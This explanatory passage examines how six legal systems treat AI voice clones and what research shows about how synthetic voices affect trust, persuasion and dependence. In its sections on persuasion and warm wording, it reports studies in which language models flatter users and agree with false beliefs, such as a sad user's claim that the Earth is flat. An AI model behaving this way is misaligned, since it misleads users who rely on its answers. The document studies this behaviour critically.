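Yin had recorded audiobooks for a media company, as Rödl & Partner's *Court ruling in China* (2024) explains. According to a case summary from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the media company gave her recordings to a software company, which built a program that could read any text in her voice. The app's operator bought that program and put it into its own product. Yin had agreed to make the recordings, but nobody had asked her about a synthetic voice. The court ruled that the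 media company's rights in the recordings did not allow it to license an AI version of her voice.

China's Civil Code forbids using a person's portrait without consent, and Article 1023 extends the rules on portraits to voices. The court held that this protection covers a synthetic voice if the public can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. It is enough if people in the relevant field recognize the voice. A narrator known only to audiobook listeners could therefore win in Beijing, although she would fail the *Midler* test in California.

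Yin asked for 600,000 yuan. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay her 250,000 yuan (about $34,500), after considering the price of similar products and how often people had played the voice. The app's operator owed no damages because it had bought the program at a reasonable price and had good reason to believe that the voice was licensed, but both it and the software company had to apologise. Apologies are a common remedy in Chinese personality cases, and they suit injuries to dignity better than lost income. Neither side appealed, according to CIPLawyer's *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024), so the ruling is final.

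The exception for innocent buyers could leave an actor able to sue only the companies at the start of the chain, which may have little money. A later Beijing case limited that risk. An online bookseller had benefited from videos promoting its parenting books in an AI version of a well-known education expert's voice. The bookseller blamed the person who had posted the videos, but the court held the bookseller jointly liable because it had a duty to check advertising made on its behalf. Chinese judges do not have to follow either decision, but the Beijing Internet Court included both in a set of model AI cases in 2025, and National Law Review published its account of Yin's case in English.

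### The German voice of Bruce Willis

German audiences know Bruce Willis by the voice of Manfred Lehmann, who dubs his films. A YouTuber with 190,000 subscribers and an online shop used an AI imitation of Lehmann's voice to narrate two videos. According to The IPKat's *Berlin Regional Court indirectly exclaims ‘Yippee-ki-yay’ to AI-voice cloning* (2025), the YouTuber argued that he had bought the AI voice and could use it, particularly for satire.

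The Berlin court ruled against him in August 2025. German judges derive a general right of personality from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development, and this right covers a person's voice. According to Hogan Lovells' *Voice Actor v. YouTube Creator*, the imitation infringed the right because many listeners assumed that Lehmann was speaking. The court also rejected the satire defence.

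The court ordered the YouTuber to pay €4,000, plus some of Lehmann's costs (LG Berlin II, 2025). According to Härting's *Voice clones by AI in court*, the €4,000 is the licence fee he had avoided. German law calls this unjust enrichment, and the claim does not depend on fault. The YouTuber therefore had to pay even though he had bought the voice from somebody else, whereas the app's operator in Beijing did not have to.

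German law also covers imitations by human impressionists. In 1989 a Hamburg court stopped a radio commercial that imitated the late comedian Heinz Erhardt. But Lehmann and Erhardt both had famous voices. An unknown narrator would find it harder to show that listeners thought they were hearing her, and a court would probably value her licence at much less than €2,000 a video.

### Denmark's right against imitations

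Denmark wants to give everyone an explicit right against realistic digital imitations. Most parties in its parliament agreed on the plan in June 2025. Kulturministeriet (2025), the Danish culture ministry, first expected the law to take effect on March 31, 2026, and a later draft moved the date to July 1. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, did not introduce the bill until October 8, and told the news agency Ritzau that she hoped it would take effect at the turn of the year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Parliament does not appear to have passed it by early December.

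The ministry's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which it notified to the European Union before introducing the bill, would create two new rights. Section 73a would forbid anyone to make "realistic digitally generated imitations" of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without consent. These characteristics include voice, appearance and movements. Section 65a would give performers a similar right over imitations of their performances. Both rights would last until 50 years after the person's death. Section 73a would also protect foreigners. It would not stop people from sharing an imitation in private.

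Under the ministry's explanatory notes, an imitation is realistic only if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. A distinctive voice can meet this test without a face. But a clear statement that the imitation is digital would usually prevent the confusion, and the person would then lose the protection. The Danish test protects the public from deception, but it could let a company sell a clone of a narrator's voice as long as it labelled the speech clearly. Under the American NO FAKES bill, by contrast, a label would not excuse an unauthorized replica.

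Section 65a might not help the narrator either. It protects performances, and a clone that reads a new book copies her voice without copying any particular performance. If she could claim under Section 65a, she could recover a reasonable fee and damages. Section 73a gives no such right, so she would have to rely on Denmark's general rules on compensation.

The draft is stronger on consent, which must be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous. Whoever publishes the imitation must prove that the speaker consented. A speaker may withdraw consent for future publications at any time, but this would not by itself end a contract, so she might still owe money for breaking one.

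Satire, parody, caricature and social criticism would be exempt unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The notes give the example of a fake police chief who encourages vigilante justice. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) confirms that the October bill keeps this limit on the exemption. Justitia, a Danish think tank, had objected that Danish law does not clearly define misinformation, and a member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*. Stampe accepts that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it.

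Critics also dispute the choice of copyright law. Folketinget (2025) records a question about an article by the Dutch copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz, who agreed with the aim but thought the legal framework was wrong. Copyright exists largely to help people share and sell creative work, while most victims of fakes want them removed. Verfassungsblog's *Copyrighting Voice and Image* (2026) adds that an intellectual property right may be transferable, which could let companies buy up the rights to people's voices.

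The ministry made its choice because the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to deal with reports of illegal content, and national law can determine what is illegal. The Danish draft is meant to provide a legal basis for such reports (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). That should help a schoolteacher who wants a fake video removed, but it does less for an actor whose clone a company sells, because she mainly needs payment and control over her contract.

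### A voice as personal data

European actors already have other rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A recording is personal data if the company, or anyone else using reasonable means, can identify the person it relates to. An actor's name on an invoice or in a filename is enough, even if the public would not recognise the voice. A synthetic imitation can also be personal data if people can identify the actor from it.

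The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly, as data that results from technical processing of someone's physical or behavioural characteristics and can uniquely identify that person. Its strictest rules apply when an organisation processes such data to identify someone.

The British tax authority, HMRC, asked callers to repeat "my voice is my password" and turned their answers into voiceprints. After a complaint from the campaign group Big Brother Watch, Britain's Information Commissioner ordered HMRC in 2019 to delete about five million voiceprints because it had not obtained valid consent. Ordinary recordings of the calls would also have been personal data, but the law treated the voiceprints differently because HMRC had made them to recognise people.

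A speech company's speaker embeddings do not fit neatly into either category. They may be able to identify an actor, but the company uses them to imitate her, so it could argue that the strictest rules do not apply. Illinois law, by contrast, may apply simply because the embeddings can identify a speaker.

Even where the strictest rules don't apply, an actor can demand a copy of her data and ask what the company uses it for, where it came from and who has received it. She can object to the use, claim compensation for harm caused by a breach and, in some circumstances, demand deletion. The company needs a legal basis for using the recordings, such as her consent, a contract with her, or an interest of its own that outweighs hers.

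These rights can cover the clone as well as the recordings. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection regulators, said that a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic her voice cannot count as anonymous. Whether a general model trained on thousands of speakers counts as anonymous depends on how easily someone could extract information about an individual speaker from it.

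Gayanne Potter, a Scottish voice actor, discovered in 2025 that the train company ScotRail was using a synthetic version of her voice, called Iona, for announcements. ReadSpeaker, a speech technology company, had built Iona from recordings she made in 2021. Potter said she had understood that the recordings were for accessibility and e-learning. ReadSpeaker replied that it had a contract with her and had already addressed her concerns. ScotRail later agreed to replace Iona.

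No court has ruled on Potter's complaint. Britain's version of the GDPR requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and bars uses incompatible with them. ReadSpeaker would therefore have to explain how train announcements fitted the purposes it gave her. She could withdraw her consent if the company relied on it, but she would have much less chance of stopping the announcements if the company relied on a contract that clearly allowed a general synthetic voice.

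### Britain and the problem of imitation

British law offers little beyond data protection and contract to a person whose voice a company imitates. The main other possibility is passing off, a claim against a trader who misleads customers into thinking its goods are connected with someone else's business. In 2015 Rihanna won such a claim against Topshop over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, because buyers were likely to think she had approved it.

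Claims to protect voices have been less successful. In 1959 the actor Alastair Sim asked the courts to stop a Heinz commercial in which another actor imitated his voice. The courts refused an interim order and left open whether passing off could protect a voice. Bette Midler won a case on similar facts in California three decades later.

In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government asked whether the country needed a new personality right to deal with digital replicas. It does not appear to have created one.

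### Indian orders for celebrities

India has no statute on personality rights either, but its judges have been much more willing to intervene. They combine the constitutional right to privacy with passing off and performers' rights under copyright law.

In July 2024 the Bombay High Court issued an interim order for Arijit Singh, one of India's most popular film singers. Several defendants offered AI tools that could turn a user's singing into his. Others used his name or image to sell goods and promote events, though Singh said he had deliberately avoided endorsements. The court held that merely offering a tool that converts any voice into a celebrity's without permission violates the celebrity's rights. The order protected his name, voice, manner of singing and mannerisms, among other things.

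The order goes further than *Waits*, which did not protect the singer's style, and puts more responsibility on toolmakers than the NO FAKES bill would. Other celebrities soon obtained similar protection. In September 2025, the Bombay court issued an order for the singer Asha Bhosle, and the Delhi High Court protected Aishwarya Rai Bachchan, Abhishek Bachchan and the film-maker Karan Johar. The Delhi court protected the singer Kumar Sanu in October.

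Judges often make these orders at the first hearing, before many defendants have appeared. Some defendants are unidentified, and the order can require platforms to take down a long list of links. If nobody contests it, the case may never reach a trial where the court would consider whether a particular video was a parody. In Johar's case, Meta argued that some of the posts he complained about were ordinary people's jokes.

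The court in Singh's case said that free speech allows criticism and commentary but not commercial exploitation of a celebrity's identity. That distinction is little help to a comedian who earns advertising money from an AI parody of Singh, because the video is both commentary and commercial exploitation. A Delhi judge was more careful in May 2024, when the actor Jackie Shroff objected to a humorous video compilation of his interviews. The judge granted orders against several merchants but refused to block the video before hearing from its creator, because doing so could endanger free expression. This is the better approach for doubtful cases. Courts can immediately stop a tool that openly sells Singh's voice, but they can usually hear from the creator of a joke before deciding whether to block it.

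### One narrator in six legal systems

A hypothetical narrator recorded 40 audiobooks ten years ago under a contract that did not mention synthetic speech. Her publisher gives the files to a software company, which clones her voice. An app company buys the clone in good faith, gives it an invented name and labels its speech as AI-generated. Only colleagues and devoted listeners recognise her. The table shows her probable legal position in each country, assuming that the publisher, the companies and most listeners are there.

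| Legal system | What she would need to show | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| China | People in the audiobook field can identify her | Damages from the publisher and software company, and an apology |
| Germany | Listeners take the clone for her | A modest licence fee, perhaps even from the app |
| Denmark, if the bill passes unchanged | People are likely to confuse the clone with her | Possibly nothing, because of the label |
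| EU data protection law | Someone can identify her from the recordings or the clone | Access to her data, probably deletion, and compensation if she proves harm |
| Britain | The same, or that customers know her voice and the clone misled them | Data rights, but probably nothing for the imitation |
| India | Her voice has commercial value, or the companies violated her privacy or performer's rights | Uncertain, since the leading orders protect celebrities |

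In Europe she should start with a data request, because it does not require anyone to recognise her voice and could reveal which companies have her recordings. But deletion will not compensate her for the years the app used the clone. She would probably have the best chance of compensation in China, where Yin won on very similar facts.

Her position would be much weaker if the software company had hired another narrator who naturally sounded like her. The company would then have no recordings of her to disclose or delete. She might still meet the Beijing court's identification test, but the court did not decide whether that would be enough, because the synthetic voice in Yin's case was made from Yin's own recordings.

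## How the sound of a voice changes trust

Copyright, contracts and personality rights mostly protect the person whose voice a company copies. A listener worries instead that the sound of an assistant's voice will make her believe or do things she otherwise wouldn't.

The usual explanation is that a listener guesses from the sound what the speaker is like, then uses that guess to decide how far to rely on what the speaker says. An audible smile adds vocal warmth, the impression that a voice is friendly and well-meaning. A brisk pace with few hesitations may suggest competence, while a pause in the right place can give the impression that somebody is thinking. An accent may suggest a shared background or trigger a prejudice. But a developer can change all these features in a synthetic voice without making its answers any more accurate.

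Researchers have measured several effects of a voice: liking (how pleasant people find it), stated trust (whether people say it seems honest or reliable when asked), and reliance (what people do, such as handing over money or accepting an answer). Persuasion experiments usually measure a fourth effect, a change of opinion.

One of these effects can occur without the others. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI could change both attitudes and behaviour, but the two effects were uncorrelated. In its second study, the amount people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in their attitudes (0.85) but not with the change in their behaviour (−0.16).

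### Judging a stranger by one word

People form an impression of a voice very quickly. For *How Do You Say 'Hello'?* (2014), McAleer, Todorov and Belin recorded 64 Scottish speakers reading a telephone conversation in a neutral tone and extracted the word "hello", which lasted about 0.4 seconds. They then asked 320 people to rate the clips from 1 to 9 on one of ten traits, including warmth, competence and trustworthiness. Because each person rated only one trait, rating a voice as warm could not lead someone to rate it as more trustworthy.

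Two dimensions accounted for about 88 percent of the variation in the average ratings. One combined warmth, likeability and trustworthiness, and the other was mainly dominance. For male voices, average ratings of trustworthiness and likeability correlated at 0.93, even though different listeners gave the two ratings. On first hearing, then, how much people say they trust a voice is almost the same as how much they like it. Men who sounded competent tended to sound both likeable and dominant, while women who sounded competent mostly sounded likeable.

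McAleer and colleagues measured the listeners' consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on the number of raters *k* and the average correlation *r* between any two of them:

$$\alpha=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

For trustworthiness, alpha was 0.93 with 28 raters, which implies that the average correlation between two raters (*r*) was only about 0.3. A company can therefore predict fairly well how a crowd will judge a voice on average, but not how a particular customer will. The experiment measured only what listeners said. They did not have to rely on the speakers, and the researchers did not test whether the trustworthy-sounding speakers were honest.

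Software can make a speaker seem more or less trustworthy. *The sound of trustworthiness* describes doing this by altering the acoustics of the word "hello", but the researchers caution that they don't know whether it works for other words or longer speech. An assistant may talk for several minutes, which gives listeners time to judge its answers as well as its greeting.

*The Time Course of Person Perception From Voices* reports that listeners form impressions of a speaker's age, gender and health before they judge trustworthiness. These early impressions may affect that judgment. For example, listeners who think they hear an older woman may judge her honesty partly by what they expect of older women.

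Pitch has no fixed effect on trust. PsyPost describes an experiment in which 118 students played money-sharing games with the speakers of 48 voices, which a researcher had made slightly higher or lower. The students' behaviour in the games consistently favoured the higher-pitched versions. But in *Persistence of voice pitch bias against policy differences*, an online experiment on elections, people choosing between otherwise identical candidates were more likely to pick the one with the lower voice. Perhaps people want a leader to sound strong and a partner to sound kind. Neither result shows what pitch a company should give an assistant that answers medical questions.

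### Personality, mind and smiles

Researchers were testing the personality of synthetic voices long before those voices sounded human. In *Does computer-generated speech manifest personality?*, Nass and Lee (2000) had people use a book-buying website where a synthetic voice read everyone the same five reviews. Half the participants heard an extroverted voice and half an introverted one, and each group contained both extroverts and introverts. Trouvain (2006) explains that the researchers created the two personalities by changing features such as the voice's pitch range, pitch level and loudness.

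In the first of two experiments reported in *Does computer-synthesized speech manifest personality?* (2001), Nass and Lee found that listeners recognised the personality of a synthetic voice. When it matched their own, they thought more highly of the voice, the reviews it read and the reviewer. The second experiment used an online auction and varied the personality of the text as well. People preferred a voice whose personality suited the words.

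These measures covered liking and stated judgment, so they don't show that anyone bought a worse book. But people responded to the voices' apparent personality even though they knew a computer was speaking, because the voices were obviously artificial. A label such as "AI-generated voice" may therefore not prevent this response. Current models can also adapt their manner to each user, so a company could apply this kind of matching to millions of people at once.

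A more natural voice can make people more likely to think a mind is behind the words. In *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, Schroeder and Epley (2016) gave people the same material as speech or text and asked whether a human or a computer had created it. Those who heard it were more likely to say a human. The effect disappeared when the speaker's voice lacked natural variation in pace and intonation, which suggests that prosody, rather than sound alone, was responsible.

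Schroeder later studied political disagreement with Michael Kardas and Nicholas Epley. In one experiment, they filmed six people explaining their real opinions on subjects such as abortion and the war in Afghanistan, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Hearing an Opinion Spoken Aloud Humanizes the Person Behind It*. People who heard an opponent's explanation judged the opponent more mentally capable than those who read it did. Schroeder said one study gave preliminary evidence that the medium might also affect how persuasive an opinion is. The humanizing effect seems good between two people, since the opponent does have a mind and the voice helps others notice it. But the same cues in an assistant's voice may lead listeners to credit it with care or understanding that its answers do not reflect.

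The investment game tests reliance better than a questionnaire does. A player decides how much money to give a partner, the experimenter multiplies that amount, often by three, and the partner decides how much to return. Players who give more take a greater risk on the partner. In *If your device could smile* (2020), Torre and colleagues had people play repeatedly with a virtual agent that spoke with or without an audible smile. Some agents returned money generously and others did not.

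People invested more with the smiling voice, and they continued to do so even after the agent treated them badly. If they had relied on the smile only until they had better evidence, the effect should have faded. This is the clearest result among the older experiments because the researchers measured a decision and the effect persisted despite reasons to distrust the agent. But investing small sums in a game is quite different from taking medical advice.

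### Spoken and written persuasion

A voice may suggest good will and a mind, but the evidence that this makes a talking assistant more persuasive than a written one is mixed. *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022) compared voice and text assistants in a marketing experiment. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people found the text assistant more human-like, which improved their attitude to the brand. Several experiments from the same Amsterdam group found that voice and text agents had similar effects overall, although people remembered brands better after reading about them.

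Poor speech quality may explain part of this. Voorveld, Panteli and colleagues, in *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents*, tested a voice whose prosody fitted the structure of what it said, for example by stressing new information. The better prosody made the agent seem more human-like and improved people's attitude to the brand. That attitude is closer to liking than to reliance, but the result suggests that experiments with older, flatter voices may underestimate the effect of today's voices.

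Current models can change people's minds in spoken conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied 616 people in Britain. Some talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views without talking to anyone. The researchers assigned the model one position, the other, or neither, and never told it to persuade anyone.

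The model assigned the position that feminism had not gone far enough moved people's opinions 0.96 points in that direction on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with the control group. The model assigned the opposite position moved them 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, the model still moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

Frantzi and colleagues also had another AI model check the transcripts for sycophancy, defined as flattering or accommodating users and avoiding really challenging their views. It found sycophancy in about nine out of ten conversations. Participants felt better after the sycophantic conversations and rated them as more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other participants' did. People who call a conversation convincing may therefore be describing how pleasant it was. The estimate of opinion change is imprecise because so few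 conversations lacked sycophancy, and the data are consistent with an effect of up to about half a point in either direction.

The researchers did not vary the voice or give anyone the same conversation as text, so the experiment shows that a talking model can change opinions but not that its sound contributed. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) doesn't show whether sound matters either. Language models persuaded 24 people in spoken conversation and 32 in text, but the study compared each group only with a control group. The control group apparently had only nine people, and those in the spoken conversations could also read a transcript.

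*The Sound of Persuasion* comes closer to isolating the effect of sound. In the study, 4,300 people talked by telephone with AI agents that tried to change their political views. The agents all had the same prompt, but some had male-sounding voices and others female-sounding ones. Overall, the voice's gender made no difference to persuasion, though female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that clashed with stereotypes about women. A very noticeable change in a voice can therefore leave its average influence the same. The researchers varied only gender, so warmth might still make a difference.

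Speech may take away one of AI's advantages in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) analysed 18,978 written conversations and found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage came largely from supplying a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, human experts they had coached could match it. A speaking assistant has a similar limit, because people can't listen as fast as they can skim. The written conversations about feminism averaged about 1,300 words in ten minutes, including the participants' own. A warm voice might make up for the lost information, but only a direct comparison of speech and text could show whether it does.

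### Counting the wrong answers people accept

A voice could cause overtrust, or more reliance than accuracy justifies. In a hypothetical example, an assistant answers 80 percent of questions correctly. Listeners accept 80 percent of its answers when it speaks in a neutral voice and 95 percent when it speaks in a warm one. The example assumes that they can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so they accept both at the same rate. The table shows the results for 100 answers.

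| | Neutral voice | Warm voice |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Right answers rejected | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 16 | 19 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 4 | 1 |

The warm voice leads listeners to accept three more wrong answers, but also 12 more right ones. If the questions are about film trivia, they are better off with the warm voice. Each additional answer they accept has an 80 percent chance of being right, so if a right answer brings a benefit *b* and a wrong one does harm *h*, accepting it is worthwhile on average when

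$$0.8\,b>0.2\,h,\quad\text{or}\quad h<4b$$

If users are asking about drug doses, a wrong answer could easily do more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. The same voice would then hurt them, even though the assistant was no less accurate.

With the neutral voice, listeners still accept 16 wrong answers, even though their acceptance rate equals the assistant's accuracy. Trust is well placed only if people accept right answers more often than wrong ones.

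The count also depends heavily on the assumption that listeners can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose instead that listeners who heard the neutral voice checked every answer and accepted exactly the 80 right ones. If hearing the warm voice instead led them to accept 15 more, all 15 would be wrong. Real listeners probably fall between these extremes, since they spot some errors and miss others. An experiment that reports only how many answers people accepted cannot show how much overtrust a voice causes. Researchers need to include wrong answers and count how many of them listeners accept.

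### Warm words and wrong answers

So far the hypothetical assistant has been equally accurate in both voices. But a warm voice persona normally uses warm words too, and training a model to use them can make its answers worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher first reported this effect in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), and *Nature* published a revised version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026).

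Researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots and rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation, while trying to keep the content the same. They trained five language models on the rewritten replies, then tested the original and warmer models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. On average, warmth training increased the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points.

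The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and was 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In one example, a user who feels down says he thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model gives a sympathetic reply that agrees with him. The researchers suggest that in human writing, warm language often appears alongside a reluctance to contradict people, so a model that learns one may also learn the other.

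The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that did worse on the knowledge test, so the training had not simply damaged them. Training three of the models on cold, direct replies to the same messages roughly maintained or slightly improved their accuracy. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but this explained little of the difference.

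These findings come from models that wrote text. Neither Ibrahim and colleagues nor the voice experiments described above tested whether systems with warm-sounding voices give less accurate answers. If one program writes an answer and another reads it aloud in a smiling tone, the tone cannot make the answer wrong.

In newer systems the two are harder to separate. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructing a model to be warm also reduced its accuracy, though the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training. Developers set GPT‑Live's tone with the same kind of written instruction, so asking only for a warmer tone of voice might also produce more agreeable and less accurate answers. This is an inference, but a developer could easily test it by asking the assistant the same questions under a warm and a neutral instruction and comparing the transcripts.

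The two effects would add up. If warm wording reduced the hypothetical assistant's accuracy from 80 percent to about 73 percent, and listeners still accepted 95 percent of its answers, they would accept about 26 wrong answers for every 100 it gave. They would accept 16 from the neutral assistant, and the warm wording would account for most of the difference.

### Familiar and famous voices

Scarlett Johansson said that when Sam Altman approached her, he thought her voice would comfort people. Her voice is warm, so it might have comforted even people who had never heard of her. If people also trust a star's voice more because they recognise it, a company that copies it takes something valuable from the star and uses it to influence listeners, possibly wronging both.

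There is some evidence that a familiar voice can increase reliance. In *Dynamic Voice Clones Elicit Consumer Trust*, Schanke, Burtch and Ray had people play the investment game with a voice agent, which spoke to some of them in a clone of their own voice. These participants trusted the agent most. The researchers also told only some participants that the agent was automated, and found no evidence that this disclosure affected trust.

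The most likely explanation is that people pictured the agent as someone like themselves, much as the extroverts in Nass and Lee's study preferred an extroverted voice. A film star's voice is familiar for a different reason and usually isn't much like the listener's own, so the result can't simply be applied to celebrities.

Fame could increase trust in other ways. Fans may like an assistant because they like the star it sounds like, or assume that she has endorsed it, as some listeners might have assumed that Tom Waits endorsed Doritos. A newsreader's voice might also make an answer seem more authoritative. But people know that a film star is not a tax expert, and some will dislike her. Recognising her voice may even remind them that the speech is synthetic, since she is presumably not answering their questions herself.

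To separate the effect of fame from that of warmth, researchers could compare a clone of the star's voice with a stranger's voice that listeners had rated as equally warm, competent and natural. Both voices would give the same answers, some of them wrong, and the researchers would count how many wrong answers people accepted from each. They would then ask participants whether they had recognised the star. If only those who recognised her accepted more wrong answers from her voice, recognition would be the likely cause. If people who had never heard of her also accepted more, the cause would be something in the sound that the ratings did not measure, and a company could get the same effect from an unknown actor.

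## Whether expressive voices increase attachment and dependence

An experiment on trust can take an hour, but measuring whether people become dependent on an assistant takes weeks, and few researchers have followed people that long while also varying the voice. The main exception is a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which does not support the simple claim that an expressive voice makes people dependent.

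### What the studies measure

Attachment is a bond with a partner someone sees as safe and reliable. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) notes that chatbots easily fit this description because they are available at any hour, cost little or nothing, and don't make users worry about being annoying. Attachment isn't harmful in itself, since people also become attached to friends.

Loneliness is the feeling of being isolated. People can feel lonely at a crowded party and not while living alone, so researchers measure contact with family and friends separately. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, emotional dependence meant distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it. Problematic use meant excessive or compulsive use that damages health or social life. Someone who chats with an assistant every evening but doesn't miss it on holiday would score low on both.

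Companies know how long every customer spends with a product, but time is a poor substitute for these questionnaires because it doesn't distinguish two hours of practising Spanish from two hours of avoiding one's family. A person can also be unhealthily dependent on a ten-minute call every night. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) cite research on video games in which intensely involved players had better outcomes than lonely people who played more casually. In their own trial, they used time only to measure how much people used the chatbot. They preferred it to counting messages because someone typing may ask several questions at once, while someone talking asks them one by one.

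### The four-week trial

Fang and her colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that 981 of the 2,539 people recruited finished. Those who finished earned $100. Nearly 70 percent had never used ChatGPT's voice feature before.

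The researchers randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. Both voice groups used Advanced Voice Mode, with a system prompt that made the neutral voice professional and emotionally distant and the engaging voice more responsive and expressive. Participants could not choose between the two voices, Ember and Sol. The researchers also assigned each participant one of three kinds of conversation: any topic, a daily personal topic such as what they were most grateful for, or a daily impersonal topic such as how historical events shaped technology. That made nine groups of about 109 people each.

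People talked longer than they typed. The average was 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. To compare the groups at the end, the researchers fitted a formula of this kind for each outcome:

$$Y_{\text{end}}=a+b\,Y_{\text{start}}+v\,V+m\,M+\dots$$

Here *Y* is the score, *V* is 1 for people in a voice group and 0 for those using text (with a separate term for each voice), and *M* is daily use. The remaining terms cover age, gender and kind of conversation. *v* is the difference in score between voice and text among people who started out alike and used ChatGPT for the same time each day, and *m* is the change in score with heavier use. The table gives the results from the first version of the paper.

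| Outcome | Neutral voice compared with text | Engaging voice compared with text | Heavier daily use, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with other people | no significant difference | +0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence | −0.07 | −0.11 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.04 |

Both voices did better than text, and the engaging voice had the lowest dependence of the three, but the differences were small. If the figures are points on the questionnaires, the largest difference is about a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Dependence was also low to begin with, averaging 1.45.

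Fang and colleagues then added a term, *cVM*, to let the difference between voice and text vary with daily use. The difference becomes *v* + *cM*, so a voice can do better than text among light users and worse among heavy ones. Something like this happened with the neutral voice. As daily use rose, its users lost more contact with others than text users did (−0.05) and showed more problematic use (+0.03). The researchers reported no such reversal for the engaging voice, which is the opposite of what one would expect if warmth were the main danger.

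Conversation topics also had unexpected effects. People who discussed personal matters were slightly lonelier afterward than those who chose their own topics (+0.03) but less dependent (−0.06), and both differences faded with longer use. Among heavy users, impersonal conversations were associated with more dependence. Someone who asks an assistant for practical help all day may come to depend on it without ever discussing feelings.

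There is a problem with comparing people who used ChatGPT for equally long. The researchers assigned the voices at random, but the participants decided how long to talk, and the voices themselves seem to have made them talk longer. If the extra time did harm, then the full effect of giving someone a voice would be

$$\text{full effect}=v+m\times\text{extra use}$$

and the comparison in the table leaves out the second part. It is a bit like testing whether larger plates make people gain weight by comparing only diners who ate the same amount. Nor does *m* necessarily measure harm, because people who were already getting lonelier may have talked more as a result.

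In a later revision of the paper, the researchers reported no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. Only the link between heavier use and worse outcomes remained. The trial is therefore poor evidence that voices protect people from dependence, and no evidence that voices cause it.

The study could also have missed an effect. The researchers first measured dependence at the end of the first week, so they would have counted any bond that formed in the first few days as part of the starting point. Most participants did little more than the required five minutes, so we can learn little from them about someone who talks to an assistant for three hours a night by choice. Because everyone used a chatbot, holidays or the season may have caused the small overall falls in loneliness and in contact with other people.

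The trial did not isolate the effect of the voice's sound either, because the system prompts changed what the assistant said as well as how it said it. Phang and colleagues used another AI model to look for emotional cues in the conversations, such as pet names and personal questions. The assistant produced more of these cues in text than in either voice, so its language may have been warmer in the text group. The engaging voice produced more cues than the neutral one, but its users did not produce more in return.

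Differences between people mattered more than the assigned voice. Participants' loneliness at the start predicted most of their loneliness at the end. People who trusted the chatbot more also tended to become more dependent on it, so a voice that raises trust might also raise dependence. However, this finding was exploratory, and the dependence could equally have led to the trust.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice

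Phang and colleagues also studied how people used ChatGPT in ordinary life. They compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with "power users", who had ranked among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. To protect privacy, they used software to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, without anyone reading them. They also surveyed 4,076 users in November 2024.

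The power users' conversations contained more signs of affection, loneliness and dependence than the control group's. Most power users almost never showed any given sign, but a few did in more than half their conversations, so an average over all users would hide the people most likely to be in trouble. Power users were also slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend, although only a minority of either group did.

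In a separate sample of nearly 400,000 conversations, most of the emotional cues were three to ten times as common in speech as in text. This is weaker evidence against voices than it seems, because the difference may partly reflect who talks to ChatGPT and when. People are probably more likely to talk when they are upset on the walk home than when they want a spreadsheet formula.

Voice users can be more likely to be lonely than text users even if voice has no effect on anyone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are lonely, and that 60 percent of the lonely users choose voice while 20 percent of the others do. Then 60 of the 240 voice users are lonely, or 25 percent, compared with 40 of the 760 text users, or about 5 percent. The same arithmetic applies to dependence. A separate event, such as a divorce, could also lead someone both to talk to the assistant and to become dependent on it.

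The older Standard Voice Mode, which read out a text model's replies, had slightly more emotional conversations on average than the more expressive Advanced Voice Mode. Phang and colleagues suggest that people may not yet have got used to the new system. Still, the difference counts against expressive sound as the main cause, because Advanced Voice Mode should then have had the more emotional conversations.

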